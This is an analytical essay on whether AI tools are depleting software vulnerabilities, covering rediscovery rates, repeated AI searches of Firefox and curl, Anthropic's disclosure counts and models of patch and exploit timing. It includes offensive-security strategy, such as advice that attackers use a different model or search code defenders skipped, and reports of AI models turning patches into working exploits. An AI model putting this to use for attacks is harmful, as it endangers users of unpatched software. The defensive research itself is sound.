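Atefi and colleagues also found that the chance of rediscovery fell steeply in the first few days after a report and then declined slowly. The formula above predicts this for development releases. If people have searched new code for only a week, another week of searching will rediscover half of the bugs they have just found, and the daily chance then drops quickly. For code that people have searched for years, the chance should be nearly constant from week to week, but Atefi and colleagues still found a small early peak in stable releases. They wondered whether hunters were holding back flaws from development versions to earn more for them after release, but the reward rules did not support this. Hunters using the same tools and following the same news would produce such a peak.

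These studies all measure how often people who report flaws find the same ones, so they leave out criminals, who don't report what they find. The closest available comparison is between outsiders' reports and 55 browser flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. In both browsers, the most common type of mistake among the exploited flaws was reading or writing outside a block of memory, which was also very common in outsiders' reports. The parts of the program where the flaws occurred differed more. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, where outsiders rarely reported flaws.

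All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. The difference probably reflects where the victims are more than how attackers search, since there is little point in attacking a version that only testers run. These cases are too few to show more than a partial overlap between the bugs attackers and defenders find. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) also suggests a partial overlap. Of five serious flaws in it, Herr and colleagues count one that somebody else had already found and used.

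### When everyone has the same tool

There is a good argument that AI will increase the overlap. Until recently, expert time was so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a small sample of the world's code. Fuzzing changed this less than one might have hoped, because somebody has to write a harness for each part of a program. An AI model can read any code it is given, so both sides can examine much more code, which makes them more likely to find the same bugs.

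If anyone who examines a piece of code finds every flaw in it, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises and then falls as both sides examine more of the code. Garfinkel and Dafoe described the same pattern for increasing effort. In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has 25 that the defender missed when each side examines a random half of the code, but only about one when each examines a random 99%.

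The argument works if flaws stay hidden mainly because nobody has read the code they are in. Many serious flaws are simple enough for a competent reader to notice, and a great deal of old code has never had such a reader. But if flaws stay hidden because they are subtle, someone can read every line and still miss some, and a better model will find more in the same code. Both kinds of flaw have low findability in the historical records, so we can't use the records to determine which kind is more common.

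Dense sampling also doesn't guarantee that two users of the same model will find the same flaws, because a model can give different answers on each run. Suppose a single run has a 50% chance of finding one flaw, a 5% chance of finding a second and a 0.5% chance of finding a third. A defender runs the model 20 times and fixes what it finds, and then an attacker runs it once. The chance that the attacker finds the first flaw still unfixed is less than one in a million, compared with 1.8% for the second and 0.45% for the third. Whoever runs the model more has an advantage, and the flaws an attacker is most likely to find are those near the limit of what the defender's runs could detect.

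An attacker would therefore do better to use a different model from the defender's, or to search where the defender hasn't looked. Attackers can already find code that fuzzing has missed, because OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which code its fuzzers reach. Defenders can respond by varying their own methods. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and company staff reported significantly different types of flaw in both browsers, so a company that replaced all its testers with one model might end up with less coverage.

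In 2026 there were signs that overlap was increasing. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in April that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An employee who handled the reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, many nearly identical reports arrive within days.

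In a second case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a Linux flaw that he called Dirty Frag, and agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready.

We don't know how much of this is due to AI. Any curious customer might find a flaw that lets them take a shop's goods for free, and we don't know how many of the store's other flaws had only one reporter. Another team had announced a serious Linux flaw, found in a one-hour AI scan, only a week before Dirty Frag, so more people than usual may have been searching Linux. Heartbleed's two finders also discovered it within days of each other, long before anyone had these tools.

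### What more overlap does to patches and secrets

If overlap increases, each patch becomes more valuable. By Rescorla's condition, if secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when an attacker would have had at least a 91% chance of finding it. The table shows how long it would take to reach 91% if the yearly chance of rediscovery stayed constant and applied to attackers.

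| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Years until the chance reaches 91% |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's collection) | 41 |
| 10.8% (Chrome) | 21 |
| 21.9% (Android) | 10 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 3.5 |

Few programs stay in use for 41 years, so at RAND's rate Rescorla's argument against publishing flaws would be strong. At 50% a year, reporting the flaw would be worthwhile well within the life of most products. In a heavy-tailed program, the harder flaws would take longer to rediscover than the table suggests. The browser rates also include only rediscoveries made before a patch came out, so the true yearly chance of rediscovery for an unpatched flaw would be higher.

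The same change makes secrecy riskier. Researchers commonly give a software maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish a flaw. If only 0.87% of flaws have a second finder in that time, the delay adds very little risk. For Android the share was about a fifth, and at the rate people reported one flaw to Anand's online store, 90 days would have brought in about 24 reports of it. If only one finder in twenty is a criminal, then by the time eleven honest people have reported a flaw, there is a 43% chance that at least one criminal has found it too. Anand recommends that makers treat critical flaws as emergencies from the first report and that researchers stop waiting the full 90 days. A shorter deadline helps only if makers can write a patch in time and users install it before attackers work out the flaw from the patch.

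Governments that keep vulnerabilities for spying face a similar problem over a longer period. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. A stock that loses 5.7% of its flaws a year takes about 12 years to lose half of them. At Android's rate it would take less than three. Each flaw that leaves the stock is one that somebody else could have used to attack the government's own citizens. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues applied their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stock as a thought experiment. They removed it from the revision, which says that public research has not established what sort of flaws governments hold. An agency could check its own stock by running public AI models on the programs in which it holds secret flaws and counting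 how many of those flaws the models find.

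## Are AI tools using up the supply of vulnerabilities?

If AI tools are using up a program's vulnerabilities, a second search of the same code should find fewer than the first. Finding many in the first search is weak evidence either way, because almost any new tool finds something in code that nobody has examined before. The commentary site Open Source Security reports that people who use AI models to search open-source projects find flaws everywhere they look, in large and small projects, and it expects millions of CVE records a year. That forecast may be right, but it describes first searches of millions of different projects. Evidence on whether the supply is running out has to come from searching the same project a third or a tenth time.

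### What a second search should find

Suppose testers have already spent 10,000 hours on each of the two imaginary programs and fixed the flaws they found, leaving 294 in the uniform program and 375 in the layered one. They then search four more times, fixing what they find each time. In the first two columns of the table, each search takes another 10,000 hours with the same tool. In the last column, the tool improves so fast that each search multiplies the total effort so far by ten.

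| Search | Uniform program, same tool | Layered program, same tool | Layered program, better tool each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 186 | 30 | 100 |
| Second | 68 | 18 | 100 |
| Third | 25 | 13 | 96 |
| Fourth | 9 | 10 | 70 |

With the same tool each time, the catches in the uniform program shrink by 63% per search, while those in the layered program shrink more and more slowly, as the 1/t law predicts. With a better tool each time (the last column), the catches hardly shrink at all, even though the testers are using up the program's flaws. Only about nine flaws remain after the fourth search, and almost nothing in the first three catches suggests that the supply is running out.

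When the tool stays the same, two catches can be enough to estimate how many flaws there were. If each search finds a share p of the N flaws present, the first catch is c₁ = pN and the second is c₂ = p(1 − p)N, so

N = c₁²/(c₁ − c₂).

For the uniform program this gives 186²/118, or 293, which is correct to within rounding. For the layered program it gives about 73, but that program contained 375 flaws. So most of the flaws can remain even when catches clearly fall. If catches don't fall, the method gives no estimate.

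### Two searches of Firefox

The Firefox team's search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and its search with Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla says a single bug of this kind in a well-defended program would have been an emergency in 2025.

The second search found 12 times as many flaws as the first. Under the 1/t law, that can happen only if the second search was much more effective. If the first search found a negligible share of Firefox's flaws, the second had to be 12 times as effective. If the first found a larger share, the factor has to be larger, and with k at 100, for example, it is about 70. Part of the gain in effectiveness presumably came from the better model and part from more computing time or from covering more of the code. Mozilla's post gives no hours or costs for either search, so outsiders can't tell how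 much each contributed.

These two figures show that Opus 4.6 was far from exhausting Firefox's vulnerabilities. To measure how close Mythos Preview came, someone would have to search version 150 again with a tool at least as good and exclude any flaws introduced in later code.

### Six months of searching curl

The program curl transfers data over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of code and perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what each search for vulnerabilities in it finds, so curl has the best public record of repeated AI searches.

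In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public yet. Under Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to a few selected companies so they could fix their most pressing problems before everybody had it. Open-source projects could apply for access through the Linux Foundation. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes how somebody with access ran the model on curl for him and sent him the results on 6 May. They listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes and one was an ordinary bug. The results also included about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

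At that point curl seemed to be running out of flaws. In the previous eight to ten months, three other AI tools (AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Mythos then added about twenty. Stenberg thought the smaller number was natural because the first tools had easier bugs to find, and he wrote that new ones were slowly getting harder to find. He also called the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing. But he didn't think the search was over, because new reports were arriving while he drafted the post.

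The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in the project's history. AISLE reported finding six of them (AISLE, 2026). SecurityWeek reported in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* that one of the 18 had been in the code since March 2001, so it had survived 25 years of use, years of fuzzing, and the Mythos search seven weeks earlier. The Mythos search had also found no memory-safety flaws, yet three of the flaws fixed in June have names that describe memory-safety mistakes. Mythos had missed at least one of these unless programmers added all three in the few weeks between.

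The main AI searches of curl were these:

| Date (2026) | Search | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 months to May | AISLE, Zeropath and Codex Security | a dozen or more | most of 200–300 fixes |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | about 20 |
| June | Security firm Trail of Bits, with OpenAI | 1 by 12 June | up to 21 |
| August | AISLE | 6 | 22 |
| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 or more, one of high severity | not published |
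| By October | AISLE's audit | 18 more | not published separately |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 | 36, and 23 not yet checked |

The June figures cover one engineer's work over a week and come from the 12 June 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, an email Stenberg sends to followers.

The August search is the clearest example of one tool finding bugs after others had stopped. On 24 August Stenberg had only three vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and Mythos, Zeropath and Codex Security had nothing to report. AISLE says that its tool then analysed the whole program and produced 29 findings a day later. By its account, the curl team rejected one as false and the other 28 were real bugs, six of which the team accepted as vulnerabilities. AISLE sells the tool, so it has an interest in reporting good results, but its count fits the project's own. Curl's September release fixed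 nine vulnerabilities, which equals the three already waiting plus AISLE's six.

AISLE was credited with five vulnerabilities before curl closed its paid bug bounty, then six in June, six in August and 18 in October, for a total of 35. A run this long without a decline would be strong evidence against depletion if the tool had stayed the same, but AISLE kept changing it and made what it calls important improvements in late summer, just before the largest batch. The series therefore resembles the last column of the earlier table, where the program may have few vulnerabilities left or many.

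The November search used OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic examines open-source projects on its own machines. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the scanner sent him 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic's tools still found about twice as many real problems in November as in May, although curl's developers had made more than a thousand bug fixes in between. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses.

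### What changed between the searches

The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each curl release gives a longer series. The figures for January, March, April and June come from Stenberg's release notes, and those for September and October come from the blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026).

| Release (2026) | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
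| January | 63 | 6 | 10 |
| March | 63 | 4 | 6 |
| April | 49 | 8 | 16 |
| June | 56 | 18 | 32 |
| September | 70 | 9 | 13 |
| October | 42 | 22 | 52 |

Ten days after the October release, the team had confirmed another 13 vulnerabilities. By 18 November its total for 2026 was 81, compared with the 176 that curl had published in its entire history up to January.

The drop in September happened because curl's exhausted maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July. It is not evidence of depletion, and the rate quadrupled in the next release.

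Search effort was also rising steeply. AISLE credits Stenberg's post about Mythos with setting off a wave of research on curl. On 5 June, 13 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to that week's *Daniel's week*, and a week later there were 18. In *The pressure* (2026), quoted in Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. By late October, about ten were arriving a day (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Curl had ended its bounty months before, so its payments don't explain the increase.

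The number of reports is a crude measure of effort, but it allows a rough check. Between the April and June releases, more than 56 reports led to 18 vulnerabilities, at most one for every three reports. In the ten days after the October release, 70 to 100 reports led to 13 vulnerabilities, or one for every five to eight. The yield per report seems to have fallen while the total rose, as we would expect from a heavy tail under a growing search. It could also mean that weaker searchers had joined in, that more people were reporting the same flaws, or that the team hadn't yet finished reviewing October's reports.

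The standard for counting a vulnerability also changed. During the autumn the project began to reject far-fetched reports that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. In the November scan, 80% of the claims were ordinary bugs, up from about 43% of reports earlier in the year, and Stenberg attributes part of the increase to the stricter standard. If curl's count falls in 2027, the stricter standard may be part of the reason.

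One discovery also leads to others. Stenberg describes researchers who wait for curl to announce a batch of fixes, then use AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. Ozment found the same clustering in OpenBSD, which kept every discovery model he tried from fitting the data. Clustering makes the supply of vulnerabilities look larger than it is during a burst of discoveries, because many of them come from the same few parts of the code.

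The kind of flaw is a better clue to why old code started yielding vulnerabilities again. Only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%, were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. The fuzzers that had worked on curl for years were good at finding those mistakes, because they tend to crash the program. At least six of the 18 flaws fixed in June let a password, a login or an open connection from one transfer carry over into another where it didn't belong. This doesn't cause a crash, but an AI model can detect it by reading the code and comparing it with how the connection is supposed to work. The new tools could therefore find flaws that the earlier search had hardly touched.

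The curl record therefore suggests that the search restarts with each new tool. It doesn't show that vulnerabilities are running out overall, and it can't be used to test the 1/t law, because effort, tools and standards all changed at once. AISLE says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux kernel releases, sees the same pattern in Linux, but it gives no counts.

### Two curves that had not begun to fall

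In *Approaching zero bugs?* (late April 2026), Stenberg asked how a project would know that it was close to having no bugs left, and proposed two measures. One was the age of vulnerabilities when reported. If AI tools can find nearly everything, they should soon have only recent mistakes left to find, and the age should fall towards zero. The other was the rate of bug fixes, which should drop once there is less to fix. He plotted both for curl, saw neither falling, and concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs. He added that one project's data are a very weak basis for statistics.

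Neither curve measures the number of reports, and both would be slow to show depletion. The age curve is a running average over all 188 vulnerabilities reported in curl by then. If the next 18 had all been a day old, the average would have fallen by only 9%. The average age of the vulnerabilities found each year would change much faster.

Better tools can also raise the age of reported vulnerabilities. The curl team uses AI tools to review new code before merging it, so some new flaws never reach a release or enter the record, and those left to report are mostly old. If reviewers caught every new mistake, the age of reported vulnerabilities would rise year after year while the supply shrank.

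As long as more bugs are waiting than a small team can fix, the rate of bug fixes depends on how fast the team works and hardly at all on how many bugs are waiting. The rate stayed between about four and six fixes a day across the five releases from January to September, and was around nine a day over about three weeks in the autumn. Stenberg wondered whether the rate would go up before it came down, and so far it has gone up.

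### Has one model already found most of the severe flaws?

The first section mentioned a guess that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. Later searches of the same code can test this guess. If it is right, 25 to 43 severe flaws remain for every 100 already found, so no later search can find as many as the first ones did.

The two AI searches of Firefox found 293 vulnerabilities. Counting only those, and treating them all as severe, the guess implies that about 75 to 125 were left in version 150. If later models find 200 more in code that was already in that version, the guess is wrong for Firefox, but if they find 60 and then almost nothing, it looks right.

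People had published 188 vulnerabilities in curl by the end of April, and Mythos added one in May. If those 189 were 70–80% of the total, between 47 and 81 would have been left. The project has since confirmed about 60 more, and in late October it was still confirming more than one a day. New code introduced some of these, but the 70–80% guess still looks too optimistic for curl's vulnerabilities as a whole.

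It covers only severe vulnerabilities, and for those it may still be right. Of the 18 flaws in the June release, 14 were low severity and four were medium. The November scan found only low-severity ones, and Stenberg said they were so trivial that the project might leave the service if this continued. Between 2021 and September 2026, curl published only two high-severity vulnerabilities.

On 15 September, an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported a third. It could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though the curl team thought such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice. The team moved its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. Three weeks earlier, three AI tools, including Anthropic's Mythos, had reported nothing. One severe flaw in such a heavily searched program is compatible with a small remaining stock, but it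 also shows that a clean result from a good tool is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

Curl is also an unusual test, because people had searched it harder than most code before any AI model did. The guess is about code in general, and a model that is the first to examine a neglected program may well find most of its severe flaws in one go.

### Mozilla's case that the flaws can run out

Two observations give Mozilla reason to expect the search for vulnerabilities to end. The Firefox team has found no type or complexity of vulnerability that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't. It has also seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If both hold generally, the model and the best humans can find the same flaws, and the model finds them cheaply.

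Mozilla thinks this favours defenders because attackers used to have an advantage. Defenders ran automatic tools over everything, while an attacker could have an expert spend months finding one bug that the tools missed. Mozilla had never expected to get rid of every such bug, so it tried to make them so expensive that only governments and others with nearly unlimited budgets could afford them. Once a machine can do what the expert does, attackers no longer gain an advantage from those months of work.

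The second observation is weaker than it sounds because the team judged each bug after the model had pointed it out. Once explained, almost any flaw looks like something a good researcher could have noticed. The sample also contains only flaws that the model found, so it can't show whether the ones still hidden are equally simple.

Curl's record is a test of the first observation. Stenberg agrees with Mozilla about the kinds of flaw AI tools find. He wrote in May that they find more of the established kinds of error, and that he had never seen one report a new kind. The flood came in the six months after he wrote this. A tool can recognise every type of mistake and still miss many instances of each.

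Mozilla's other argument, about modules that people can understand, is a good one against flaws that nobody could comprehend, but it doesn't rule out flaws in how two clear modules interact. The curl library has 312 options, which makes 48,516 possible pairs and about five million sets of three, without counting the order in which a program sets them. Stenberg complains that AI tools keep trying these combinations and reporting each odd result as a vulnerability, though most of the sequences would never occur in real use.

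This is also the mechanism suggested earlier for the 1/t law, in which obscure flaws need several conditions at once. If it is right, human-readable code can still have a long tail of flaws, some needing two conditions, others three, and so on. The tail ends where a harmful flaw needs too many conditions to matter to anybody. Many of the combinations of conditions that curl's maintainers now reject are probably past that point, and so of no use to an attacker.

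Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI systems write more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand. The difficulty of finding flaws could then grow as fast as the tools improve, or faster. Developers have to maintain the limit on that difficulty.

### Programs with infinitely many flaws

There are two logical arguments that vulnerabilities are unlimited. *Vulnerability Abundance* summarises one by Spring and Illari, which starts from results in the theory of computation such as Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour. Spring and Illari conclude that there is no reason to doubt that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited.

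The theorem rules out a perfect scanner for all programs, so a clean result from a general-purpose tool is never a proof that a program is safe. But people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that only prints a fixed greeting and stops clearly has no flaws. The theorem also doesn't show how many flaws a typical program has, so it is no evidence that the number is large.

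The other argument is the formal proof in *Vulnerability Abundance*. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with 11 deliberate flaws of well-known types. Each run writes and compiles a new module containing five more. The modules differ in details such as the size of a block of memory, and each is a separate component that programmers could repair on its own, so under CVE Program rules each new flaw gets its own identifier. After n runs there are 11 + 5n vulnerabilities, a number with no upper limit, so the set of all vulnerabilities is infinite.

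The proof includes replies to the most obvious objections. Real computers have finite counters, so the C version would stop after about 10.7 billion flaws, but a theoretical machine with unlimited memory would not. The CVE Program might reject some of the five types as copies, but a single accepted type would still give an infinite series.

These answers are sound within their limits, but the proof is about the set of all software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos write that it doesn't imply that any individual piece of software has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that it may be possible to find and patch every flaw in a well-engineered program. This fits poorly with their claim that the result settles the debate over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, because that debate was about real programs. Geer asked whether fixing one flaw in a particular program makes a detectable difference.

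The factory's new flaws also arrive in new code, so they count as replenishment, like the flaws that programmers add with each release. They come at the fastest rate anybody could design. They are easy to find, because anyone who reads the part of the program that writes the modules knows where all the future flaws will be and can prevent them by deleting that part. So a program can have an infinite supply of flaws without a heavy tail, and a tail can outlast any search that people will pay for even when the program has only 800 flaws.

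A fixed version of a real program has a finite number of flaws if two flaws count as different only when repairing them means changing different sets of lines. A program of 176,000 lines then has at most 2^176,000 flaws, because that is the number of ways to choose a set of lines. This number has about 53,000 digits. Mozilla is therefore right that the defects are finite, but to argue that they are running out, we also need to know how hard it is to find the next one.

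### Exhaustion at a price

It is more useful to call a program exhausted for a given attacker when that attacker would probably find nothing new with the money they are willing to spend. By the earlier formula, an attacker who puts in effort s after defenders have put in t finds k·ln(1 + s/t) flaws on average. The attacker has about a nine-in-ten chance or better of finding nothing when this average is no more than 0.1.

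For the layered program, where k is about 43, that takes defenders 430 times the attacker's effort. If a criminal will spend $10,000 running an AI model, defenders need to have spent about $4.3 million running an equally good one. Against a government that will spend $1 million on this one program, they need to have spent $430 million. A cheaper model reduces both sides' costs, but, as with Anderson's faster tool, the ratio stays the same until the search reaches the end of the tail.

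The ratio has to be high because an attacker may need only one flaw. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that if three or four families of software run on 90% of machines, an attacker with one working exploit for each can threaten nearly all of them. Removing 90% of the flaws in such a program makes each attack more expensive but doesn't prevent attacks.

A ratio of 430 to 1 is more achievable than it sounds for a program like curl, because the defenders' hours add up. AISLE, Anthropic, OpenAI's partners and hundreds of strangers have all searched the same code and reported what they found, and all their hours count towards t. An attacker has only his own hours and those of anyone willing to share secrets with him. The flood of reports that wore out curl's maintainers has also left a lone attacker with a poorer chance of finding a vulnerability there than almost anywhere else.

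A hotel that built its own booking site has no such crowd. If the site resembles the layered program, a thief who pays for a search as thorough as the owner's can still expect to find about 30 new flaws.

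## How dangerous is the transition, and what would shorten it?

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until the fix is installed. If a researcher discovers the guessable booking number in the hotels' software, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the software's maker. The maker then has to write, test and release a patch, and each hotel has to install it. Releasing the patch adds to the danger for hotels that haven't installed it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

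The *patch lag* is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix. A better search tool finds flaws sooner but does not speed up fixing them or installing the fixes. The *transition* begins when the tool appears and ends when makers have fixed the flaws it exposes and users have installed the fixes, so its length depends heavily on the patch lag.

### 37,966 candidates and 629 patches

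Anthropic publishes a count for nearly every step from finding a flaw to installing its patch. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and released patches for 629 flaws. Anthropic has no figure for installation and warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

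When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), quotes the figures for 22 May, which allow a comparison with November.

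| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received six to seven new reports for every patch they released.

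Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that few patches had appeared partly because many reports were still within the usual 90-day limit for a fix, and because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug that Mythos had found. Finding bugs, however, was cheap. Carlini and colleagues write that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely.

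Outsiders have disputed these numbers. Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and concluded that fixing had stalled (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

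Anthropic's headline count doesn't fit that conclusion. VulnCheck recorded 421 patches on the same dashboard in early September, so the total rose by 208 to 629 in about eight weeks, slightly faster than over the summer. The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends. Outsiders can check 217 of the fixes but have to trust Anthropic about the other 412.

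The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had predicted that other people would find and fix the flaws while they sat in Anthropic's queue, and it interprets the duplicates as evidence of this. Some may instead be cases where Anthropic's models reported the same flaw twice. If VulnCheck is right, honest researchers are rediscovering these flaws quickly, and criminals could also be finding them before they are fixed.

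### A model of the race

Lohn and Jackson, whose model of creative search tools appeared earlier, also modelled the share of machines an attacker could break into on each day after a flaw becomes public. A machine is exploitable if working attack code, called an exploit, exists and the machine's owner has not installed a patch.

Makers have a patch ready before the flaw becomes public in 78% of cases. For the other 22%, Lohn and Jackson fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to data on past patches. The chance that a patch exists *t* days after publication is

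1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57).

If the exponent were 1, an unpatched flaw would have the same chance of getting a patch each day. With an exponent of 0.57, developers tend to write a patch early or leave the flaw for a long time. Half of these patches arrive within ten days, but a tenth take more than 78 days.

Installing patches is slower. In one study, half the machines had a typical patch after about 100 days. Lohn and Jackson therefore assume that the unpatched share falls as e^(−t/144), with *t* now counted from the patch's release, so the average wait for installation is 144 days. They estimate the share of flaws that have an exploit after *t* days as 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t), which gives 43% after a month and 62% after 100 days.

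The exploitable share is the share of machines without the patch multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit. It peaks at 41% after 55 days and is 8.5% after a year. The table shows what the formulas give when one step speeds up.

| | After 30 days | After 100 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays as measured | 39% | 37% | 8.5% |
| Patches written instantly | 35% | 31% | 6% |
| Installation five times as fast | 27% | 10% | 0.4% |
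| Exploits written instantly | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| Exploits written instantly, installation five times as fast | 62% | 15% | 0.5% |

Writing patches instantly barely helps, because most of the delay comes after the patch is written. Installing patches faster helps far more, even against attackers who have an exploit on the first day. Lohn and Jackson conclude that automating exploit writing would help attackers more than automating patch writing would help defenders, and that faster installation could matter more than either.

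The first row applies only to flaws that became public before a patch existed. In the other 78% of cases, the maker has a patch ready, so the second row applies from the start. Attackers can still exploit about a third of machines for months.

The exponential curve for patch installation probably underestimates how many machines stay unpatched. It implies that only 0.6% lack a given patch after two years, but some owners never install patches. If a tenth of machines never get updates, over 10% will still lack the patch after two years, and faster installation on the others can't bring that share below 10%.

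### How 2026 differs from the model

Lohn and Jackson's data come from years when people wrote exploits by hand. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in its next release, so the test resembled an attack that uses a known flaw against users who have not yet patched it.

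Publicly available models can also speed up this work. Himanshu Anand, the analyst whose online-store flaw had eleven reporters, used a language model to turn the code changes in security patches for the web framework React into a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, experienced engineers used to need days. Two serious Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, came out within a week of each other in spring. Iranian attackers were hijacking servers with Copy Fail within days, and Microsoft confirmed attacks using Dirty Frag within 24 hours.

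Estimates of how quickly flaws are attacked differ enormously. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two companies are evidently measuring different sets of flaws, and both sell products to customers worried about attacks. Still, both estimates fell, and even the longer one, 80 days, is shorter than the 100 days it takes for half of machines to get a typical patch.

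Patches seem to be taking longer to write, at least for open-source software. Lohn and Jackson's curve implies that 97% of patches should exist 164 days after publication, which is the time between Anthropic's counts of 22 May and 2 November. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May. Maintainers had patched at most 39% of them by November, even if all 629 patches counted by then were for those flaws. The share would be at most 59% if a third of the reports were mistaken.

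The comparison is rough because the curve starts when a flaw becomes public, which puts pressure on the maker, while Anthropic reports flaws in private. Still, the comparison suggests that Lohn and Jackson's advice to concentrate on installing patches depends on makers being able to keep up with reports. When the makers are volunteers with thousands of reports waiting, users often have no patch to install.

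An unpatched flaw known only to honest researchers is less dangerous than one with a published patch that half of users haven't installed, because attackers can learn about the flaw by reading the patch instead of having to find it themselves. The backlog could therefore become more dangerous as maintainers work through it, unless users also install patches faster.

### A flood of fixes

The race model follows one flaw at a time, but users have to install fixes for many at once. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of new CVE records for 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward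 66,000* (2026). Part of the increase came from GitHub and VulnCheck filing records for old flaws.

Microsoft's monthly updates are a more direct measure of how much there is to install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the July update fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time. The October update fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. The November update fixed more than a thousand. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found.

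The number of fixes waiting on a computer is, on average, the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average delay. A computer that needs ten fixes a month and gets each after 144 days has about 47 missing at any time. If eight times as many arrive, as in Microsoft's October update, it has about 380 missing. To get back to 47, its owner would have to install each fix after 18 days. (One computer doesn't need every Microsoft fix, but the proportions are the same.)

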